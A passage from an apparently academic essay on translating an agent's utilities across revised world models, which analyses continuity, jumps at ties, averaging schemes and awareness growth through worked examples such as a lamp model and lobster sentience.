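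The argument has two steps. First, a person's state space contains information about values that is missing from what the person currently finds rewarding. Psychologists have found that people divide events at changes of place and at surprises. They have also found that French speakers are more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when a moving figure changes direction. Such habits come from perception, culture and personal history as well as from current goals. Extending this to abandoned values is partly conjecture, because the philosopher has found no experiment that tests it directly. Second, since the state space influences choices and doesn't simply follow from present rewards, it should count as part of what the person values.

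The argument doesn't always apply to artificial agents. If engineers want a robot to walk through hedge mazes, they can fix the reward first and then choose the state space that produces the best plans with an acceptable amount of computation. The state space then only reflects the reward. The argument also doesn't apply to ideal agents that can evaluate every possibility in full detail, because it depends on human limits of memory and computation.

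If the view is right, two models that differ only in how they divide the same possibilities can embody different values, and a distance that assigns them zero distance is too coarse for a human agent. The distance could then legitimately depend on some features of the representation, but not on all of them. For example, the fact that someone plans by asking "meat or dairy?" is no reason for the distance to depend on whether temperature is measured in Fahrenheit or Celsius.

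The second step is more doubtful than the first. Another example is a man who cares about birds and is buying windows. He sorts the windows by single and double panes, although he knows that a visible coating matters much more to birds. The philosopher would call the man ambivalent about birds if he regularly overlooked such distinctions. But the man may have taken the categories from the shop's catalogue, and he would probably thank anyone who pointed out the coating. How a person reacts to such a correction seems better evidence of their values than how they sorted the options.

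The definition can also become circular, as with reward labels in bisimulation. If the state space contains values and also affects the distance, a change of values makes the revision count as large, and the continuity requirement then permits that change. Fixing the relevant divisions before the revision can avoid this. The distance would then keep "meat" and "dairy" apart in both models, even if the new model no longer uses those categories.

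### What each distance ignores and what it needs

The candidate distances differ in which rewritings of a model they ignore, and all of them require a choice that the models don't determine. The comparison also includes the causal abstraction error, although it is not strictly a distance because it runs in only one direction.

| Distance | Rewritings it ignores | Choices it still needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
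| Predictive distance $d_\lambda$ | Any change to hidden states that leaves all predictions the same | Observables and actions; time weighting $\lambda$ |
| Fisher distance | Sufficient summaries of the data; smooth changes of scale | Observables; what counts as one observation, and how many there are |
| Bisimulation distance | Renaming states; splitting or merging states that behave alike | Labels and the distance between them; discount factor; which states to compare |
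| Lax bisimulation distance | The same, and also renaming actions | The same, and also which actions may be paired |
| Armstrong's length | Any rewriting that fits perfectly along a permitted relation | Permitted relations |
| Gromov-Wasserstein distance | Any renaming of states that keeps their probabilities and the distances inside each model | Inner scale; a probability for each state |
| Causal abstraction error | Details that the coarse model can leave out without error | Map between the models; interventions; distance between coarse states |
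| Distance from a class of utility functions | Differences that don't change the expected value of any function in the class | Class of utility functions; shared outcomes |
| Le Cam distance | Any reversible recoding of the observations, even in one model only | Shared parameter |
| Algorithmic information distance | Rewritings by short programs, up to an additive constant | Encoding of models as strings; programming language |

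## Finding jumps in a translation and deciding whether they are faults

A translation can be continuous at almost every model and still jump at a few, where a tiny correction to the world model completely changes what the agent wants. De Blanc's procedure has such points because it chooses the best-fitting map. When two maps fit equally well, a slight change in either model can change which map it chooses.

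### A jump at a tie

Suppose an agent's old model has two states, R and L, which never turn into each other. A lamp is bright with probability 0.6 in R and 0.4 in L, and the agent values R at 1 and L at 0. The new model has two states, $a$ and $b$, that also never turn into each other. The lamp is bright with probability $0.5 + \eta$ in $a$ and $0.5 - \eta$ in $b$.

There are two one-to-one matchings. The straight matching pairs $a$ with R and $b$ with L, and the crossed matching does the opposite. Let the misfit of a matching be the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences from each new state's readings to its partner's, using natural logarithms. The crossed misfit exceeds the straight one by

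$$4\eta \ln 1.5 \approx 1.62\,\eta,$$

so the straight matching fits better when $\eta$ is positive and the crossed one when $\eta$ is negative. If the agent corrects $\eta$ from 0.001 to −0.001, the utility of $a$ drops from 1 to 0, although the probability of a bright lamp in $a$ has only fallen from 0.501 to 0.499.

De Blanc allows stochastic maps, but these don't remove the jump. Because the states last forever, mapping a state to the other model and back should return the same state, and a blended map prevents this. Suppose the map sends a small share $e$ of each new state to the wrong partner. With one action, this adds about $4e$ to the transition terms of de Blanc's score and subtracts only about $0.17e$ from the sensor terms. The best map is therefore still one-to-one.

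The new models with $\eta = 0.001$ and $\eta = -0.001$ differ only in which state has which name, and in both of them the brighter state gets utility 1, so nothing jumps when we compare the models as wholes. But an agent is usually in a particular state. If it is in $a$, the correction changes its forecast of the next reading by 0.002 and the value of its situation by 1. Renaming the states does not remove this difference, because the agent was in the brighter state before the correction and is in the dimmer one after it.

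To find ties in larger models, one can compare the best matching with the runner-up. Suppose the runner-up's misfit is larger by $g$, and no matching's misfit changes by more than $K$ per unit of change in the model. Then the best matching stays the same for all changes smaller than $g/(2K)$. In the lamp example at $\eta = 0.1$, $g$ is 0.162 and $K$ is about 2, so the best matching cannot switch for changes in $\eta$ below 0.04. It actually switches after a change of 0.1. A small $g$ is harmless if the two matchings give every state nearly the same utility.

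The search for the best map can also produce jumps. De Blanc's hill climbing found several local optima for the corridor, so two runs on the same pair of models can return different maps. Comparing the translated utilities from several runs is an easy test for this.

### Smoothing the choice

An obvious repair is to average over the matchings instead of choosing one. Each matching gets a weight proportional to $\exp(-\text{misfit}/0.1)$, and the utility of a new state is the weighted average of the utilities the matchings give it. The utility of $a$ is then 0.504 for $\eta = 0.001$ and 0.496 for $\eta = -0.001$, so the jump is gone.

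However, the blending continues even when it is not needed. At $\eta = 0.1$ the two models are identical, so $a$ should get utility 1, but it gets 0.835 because the crossed matching keeps some weight. This violates de Blanc's second desideratum, that the translation between isomorphic models should be an isomorphism. If the misfit also includes the divergences in the other direction, as de Blanc's score does, the three values become 0.508, 0.492 and 0.962. The last is closer to 1 but still below it.

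The shortfall compounds if the agent keeps translating its latest utilities. With the one-directional misfit, translating into an identical model shrinks the difference in utility between the two states from 1 to 0.67. Ten such translations shrink it to 0.018, although the agent has learned nothing. Replacing 0.1 in the formula with a smaller number reduces this loss but makes the transition at the tie steeper. For $a$ to have a utility of 0.999 when the models are identical, the number has to be 0.023, which raises the largest slope from about 4 to about 17 units of utility per unit of $\eta$.

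A different weighting avoids this trade-off for the lamp. It gives each matching a weight equal to the *other* matching's share of the total misfit. When the models are identical, the straight matching has no misfit and gets all the weight, so $a$ is worth exactly 1. Near the tie, $a$ is worth 0.510 and 0.490. The formula is undefined only when both misfits are zero, which requires R, L, $a$ and $b$ all to have the same probability of a bright lamp.

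### Why some jump must remain

No other formula can repair that last case. Let a bright lamp have probability $0.5 + s$ in R, $0.5 - s$ in L, $0.5 + t$ in $a$, and $0.5 - t$ in $b$. The agent still values R at 1 and L at 0. Let $f(s, t)$ be the utility that a translation gives to $a$, and suppose the translation respects every isomorphism.

- If $t = s \neq 0$, the only isomorphism pairs $a$ with R, so $f(s, s) = 1$.
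- If $t = -s \neq 0$, the only isomorphism pairs $a$ with L, so $f(s, -s) = 0$.

As $s$ shrinks to zero, both pairs of models approach the same pair, in which all the states are alike, but the utility of $a$ stays at 1 along one path and at 0 along the other. This makes $f$ discontinuous at $(0,0)$, whatever value it has there. So no translation can be continuous in both models and respect every isomorphism.

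The proof also shows that the Lipschitz constant has to grow near the symmetric case. For a fixed $s$, moving $t$ from $s$ to $-s$ has to change the utility of $a$ by 1, so the constant is at least $1/(2s)$. That is 5 for the original lamp, 50 for $s = 0.01$ and 500 for $s = 0.001$. For the original lamp, a utility of $0.5 + 5\eta$ for $a$ reaches this minimum, at least for $\eta$ between −0.1 and 0.1. This utility is the average score of an experiment of Kosoy's kind that takes one reading and scores 3 for bright and −2 for dim. The scores have to grow without limit as R and L become more alike.

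The proof doesn't rule out De Blanc's third desideratum, which requires only that nearly isomorphic models get a near-isomorphism. When $s$ and $t$ are both small, the straight and crossed matchings are both near-isomorphisms, so either is acceptable. The desideratum doesn't require neighbouring pairs of models to get the *same* near-isomorphism, so a best-fit rule can satisfy it and still jump. The desideratum is therefore weaker than continuity.

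*Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) proves a related result for machine learning. Canonicalization converts inputs that differ only by a symmetry into one standard form, for example by listing a set of points in a standard order. Sorting numbers is continuous, but no continuous standard order exists for points in a plane. Sorting them by their first coordinate, for instance, jumps when two points at different heights pass each other horizontally.

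Dym and colleagues preserve continuity by averaging a function over several orderings, with weights that vary with the input. For ten distinct points in a plane, an unweighted average preserves continuity only if it uses all 3,628,800 orderings, whereas a weighted one needs at most 18. Averaging has no drawback here because it leaves a function that already ignores the order unchanged. It does have one in a translation, since respecting isomorphisms means putting all the weight on one matching, however close the models are to a tie. Dym and colleagues also relax their conditions at symmetric inputs, but that doesn't help with the lamp either, because the contradiction comes from models near the symmetric one.

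One requirement has to be dropped, and continuity at the symmetric case seems the least harmful to lose. An agent that strongly prefers R to L when the two hardly differ bases its values on a distinction that its model barely contains. One could instead supply information from outside the two models, such as a record of which new state the agent's designers regard as the successor of R. The evidence that prompts a revision often suggests such a correspondence. But an agent that uses this information no longer relies on structure alone, so this option gives up de Blanc's first desideratum.

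### Jumps in what the agent does

Continuous values can still produce discontinuous behaviour. Suppose an agent has a finite set of actions, and the expected utility of each varies continuously with the world model. Berge's maximum theorem then guarantees that the best attainable expected utility also varies continuously, but it guarantees less about which action is best. If an action is best in every model of a sequence that approaches a limit, it is among the best in the limit. Another action may tie with it there and be better in models beyond it, so the agent's choice can jump.

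*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which an arbitrarily small error reverses the choice. One action succeeds with probability 0.5. The other succeeds with probability $0.5 - \varepsilon/2$ in reality and $0.5 + \varepsilon/2$ in the agent's model. The model's predictions are off by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, yet an agent that relies on them chooses the wrong action for every positive $\varepsilon$. But if success is worth 1, the mistake lowers the agent's expected reward by only $\varepsilon/2$, which is 0.005 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01.

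They also give an example of the reverse. The next state has two components, only one of which affects the reward, and the model is always wrong about the other. The total variation distance between the predicted and actual next-state distributions is 1, the maximum, but the model still gives every policy exactly the right value.

The continuity requirement should not extend to actions. The lemma on policies in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, applied to a connected space of models instead of states, implies that an agent could never respond to what it learns if its choice among discrete actions were continuous and deterministic. An agent can make its choice continuous by randomising, for example with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\text{utility}/0.01)$. With two actions, this lowers expected utility by at most 0.0028, because the agent often picks the worse action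 only when the two have nearly equal utility.

Zhu and colleagues recommend a different precaution, in which the agent keeps its existing behaviour unless the predicted advantage of a new one exceeds a bound on the effect of the model's errors. This keeps the agent from switching back and forth between nearly tied actions after a small revision to its model.

When an agent switches between tied actions, the jump is usually harmless by the agent's own standards, because the actions have equal utility. A jump in translation changes those standards, because the translation switches between matchings that fit the models equally well but may give the same state opposite utilities.

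### Loops and routes

An agent that revises its model repeatedly may return to a model it held before, and ideally its values would return too. De Blanc's two corridor maps nearly undo each other, except at the middle cell of the five-cell corridor. Mapping that cell to the four-cell model and back gives the middle cell again with probability only 0.276.

The effect on values can be worse than you would expect from this number. Suppose an agent with the five-cell model values the middle cell at 1 and the others at 0. It briefly comes to believe in the four-cell corridor and translates its utilities with de Blanc's maps, then returns to the five-cell model and translates them back. The three inner cells are now worth 0.270, 0.276 and 0.283. The agent values the middle cell much less than before and slightly prefers the cell to its right.

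A second loop changes these utilities by less than 0.003, because the damage occurred when the agent reduced three inner cells to two. When loops start from the four-cell model, the first does less damage, but later loops add to it. If the agent values only the third of the four cells, one loop leaves that cell worth 0.856 and the second cell worth 0.134. After ten loops they are worth about 0.48 and 0.43, so the original preference has nearly disappeared.

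Values can also change over a loop in which no single step loses anything. Let the room with the lamp contain a buzzer as well, and let the two states have these probabilities, where $\theta$ is an angle:

| | Lamp bright | Buzzer on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R | $0.5 + 0.1\cos\theta$ | $0.5 + 0.1\sin\theta$ |
| L | $0.5 - 0.1\cos\theta$ | $0.5 - 0.1\sin\theta$ |

At $\theta = 0$ this is the original lamp with an uninformative buzzer. Suppose the agent's estimates drift from $\theta = 0$ to $\theta = 180°$ in steps of one degree. No probability changes by more than 0.002 in any step, and the two states never become alike. The best matching at every step is R with R and L with L, so the agent carries its utilities over unchanged. At the end, the lamp is bright with probability 0.4 in R and 0.6 in L. The agent is back at the model it started from, with the names R and L swapped, and it now values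 the state it used to consider worthless.

When the agent returns to its starting point, adding up the distances along the way doesn't show whether the combined relation between the first and last models pairs each state with itself. The triangle inequality for Armstrong's length $L(r)$, for example, only limits how badly that relation can fit.

If the agent instead translated directly from its original model each time, it would end up valuing the brighter state, as it should. But at $\theta = 90°$ the lamp is bright with probability 0.5 in both states, so the two matchings with the original model fit equally well, and the best fit switches. In this example, an agent that uses one-to-one matchings must accept either values that depend on the route or a jump along the way. The jump seems preferable, since an agent that has kept its original model can at least detect it.

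### Robustness and thresholds

The best argument for requiring continuity is that world models are always slightly wrong. Agents estimate probabilities from limited data, and a translation that jumps turns small estimation errors into large errors in value. Suppose the true value of $\eta$ is 0.001 and the agent estimates it from 1,000 readings in state $a$. The estimate has a standard error of about 0.016, so it has the wrong sign almost half the time. Under the best-fit rule, it is then almost a matter of chance whether the agent seeks $a$ or avoids it. Designers would also find it hard to test such an agent, since good behaviour under one model would be weak evidence of good behaviour under a model that differs in the third decimal place. Anyone who could tamper slightly with the agent's evidence could also reverse its goals.

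The best argument against requiring continuity is that some small changes in a model matter. Suppose an agent cooks lobsters and regards their struggling in hot water as a reflex. It then comes to believe that lobsters are sentient and that the water hurts them. Its predictions of what lobsters do barely change, so the two models are close under a predictive distance. But the agent ought to value cooking a live lobster very differently, and a strict continuity requirement would prevent that change.

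A defender of continuity can reply that the predictive distance is too coarse for this agent. If "sentient" is one of the labels that bisimulation compares, the models are far apart and the large change of values does not violate continuity. This reply is right about the lobster, but one can excuse any jump by choosing a finer distance. Even the jump at the tie is allowed if one declares that models with positive and negative $\eta$ are far apart. The reply therefore works only if someone can say why the new distinction matters without mentioning the translation. Most people can do this for sentience, but the only reason anyone has to separate models by the sign of $\eta$ is that the best-fit rule switches there.

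Uncertainty also makes many thresholds gradual. If cooking a sentient lobster is worth −1 and cooking an insentient one is worth 0, an agent that gives sentience a probability of $p$ values cooking at $-p$, which is continuous in $p$. Observation can't raise $p$ quickly if the two hypotheses make nearly the same predictions. Suppose lobsters rub an injured claw with probability 0.51 if they are sentient and 0.50 if they are not. Each observed rub multiplies the odds of sentience by 1.02, so raising $p$ from 1% to 50% takes at least 232 rubs. Uncertainty also smooths a theory on which a creature is sentient when some feature of its brain exceeds a critical level. If the agent thinks the critical level is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the value it gives to cooking the creature changes, per unit of the feature, by at most 5 times the difference in value between the sentient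 and insentient cases.

This answer assumes that the agent already had the hypothesis of sentience and only adjusted its probability. An agent that had never thought of the hypothesis has no $p$ to raise. Its values may change all at once when it first considers the hypothesis, even without a new observation.

### Growing awareness without a distance

Economists and philosophers have studied this kind of change as growing awareness. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) ask how an agent's preferences should change when it discovers new acts, new consequences or new links between them. They specify what must stay exactly the same, without using a distance between the old and new models.

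They build each state by specifying which consequence each act would have, so two acts and two consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine, while discovering a third act instead splits each of the original four states in two, giving eight.

One of their axioms, invariant risk preferences, requires the agent to rank lotteries over the old consequences as it did before. Together with the usual axioms of expected utility, this implies that the new utility function agrees with the old one on every old consequence, apart from a possible change of scale. Another axiom requires the agent to keep its preferences between acts that differ only in the old states, so the ratios between the old probabilities stay the same. If three states had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the agent gives a newly discovered state a probability of 0.1, the old states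 now have 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. This rule is called "reverse Bayesianism" because it reverses ordinary Bayesian updating, which removes states and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion.

Karni and Vierø's rule is stricter than continuity about the utilities of old consequences. Continuity lets them change a little after a small revision and a lot after a large one, whereas the rule keeps them fixed however large the discovery. The rule is more lenient about what is new, because the axioms don't restrict the probability of the new possibility or the utility of a new consequence. An agent that discovers a consequence with an enormous negative utility may therefore reverse all its plans without breaking the rule.

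For a translation problem, the main limitation of invariant risk preferences is that the rule needs some old consequences to survive. If the agent replaces atoms with quantum fields and the two models have no consequences in common, the rule doesn't apply. The lobster example shows a subtler difficulty. If "cooking a lobster" counts as the same consequence before and after the discovery, its utility has to stay at 0, which is wrong. If "cooking a lobster that feels pain" counts as a new consequence, the rule doesn't constrain its utility. The result depends on how one divides up the consequences, so the rule still depends on representation even though it doesn't use a distance. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) come closer to describing how one model replaces another, by letting a discovery also rule out states that the agent had considered possible.

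Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, argue that even the rule about probabilities fails in general. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you suspect an affair. Another friend points out that they may be planning a surprise party for you, which you had not thought of. This makes an affair less probable relative to an innocent friendship, so the ratio between two old possibilities changes. In an example they cite from Anna Mahtani, you believe that the tails side of a ten pence coin always shows a lion, and you give heads and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. You then realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The probability of heads stays at 0.5, but the lion's probability must fall.

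Steele and Stefánsson consider it ad hoc to defend the rule by saying that the old propositions have changed their meaning and that the rule never applied to them. They conclude that no general rule for conservative change exists, because when awareness grows, there is no clear boundary between the beliefs this affects directly and the rest. They take an agent's basic values as given, so their conclusion concerns beliefs, but the lobster example suggests that values have no such boundary either.

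They do defend a principle about *foreseen* changes of preference. If you predict that merely becoming more aware would reverse a preference, you should not hold that preference now. Otherwise you would be willing to pay to stop your better-informed self from acting on what it knows. The principle doesn't cover experiences that transform a person's fundamental values, and learning that lobsters suffer might be such an experience. It also permits large changes if they cancel out in expectation. For example, someone who now gives sunshine a probability of 0.4 may expect to give it either 0.2 or 0.6 later, with equal chances.

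Similar reasoning about ordinary evidence counts against the best-fit rule. Suppose the lamp was bright in 501 of 1,000 readings in state $a$. The rule values $a$ at 1. But if the agent started with no opinion about the lamp, it should think $\eta$ is positive with a probability of only about 0.525, so it can foresee that further readings may well reduce the value of $a$ to 0. An agent that averages the translated utilities over its uncertainty about $\eta$ values $a$ at 0.525 instead, and at 0.475 if the lamp was bright 499 times. With 501,000 bright readings out of a million, the average rises to 0.977. The agent's values then change sharply only where its evidence is strong enough to show whether $\eta$ is positive or negative. Averaging removes the sensitivity to noise, but it doesn't justify letting a real difference of 0.001 decide what the agent wants.
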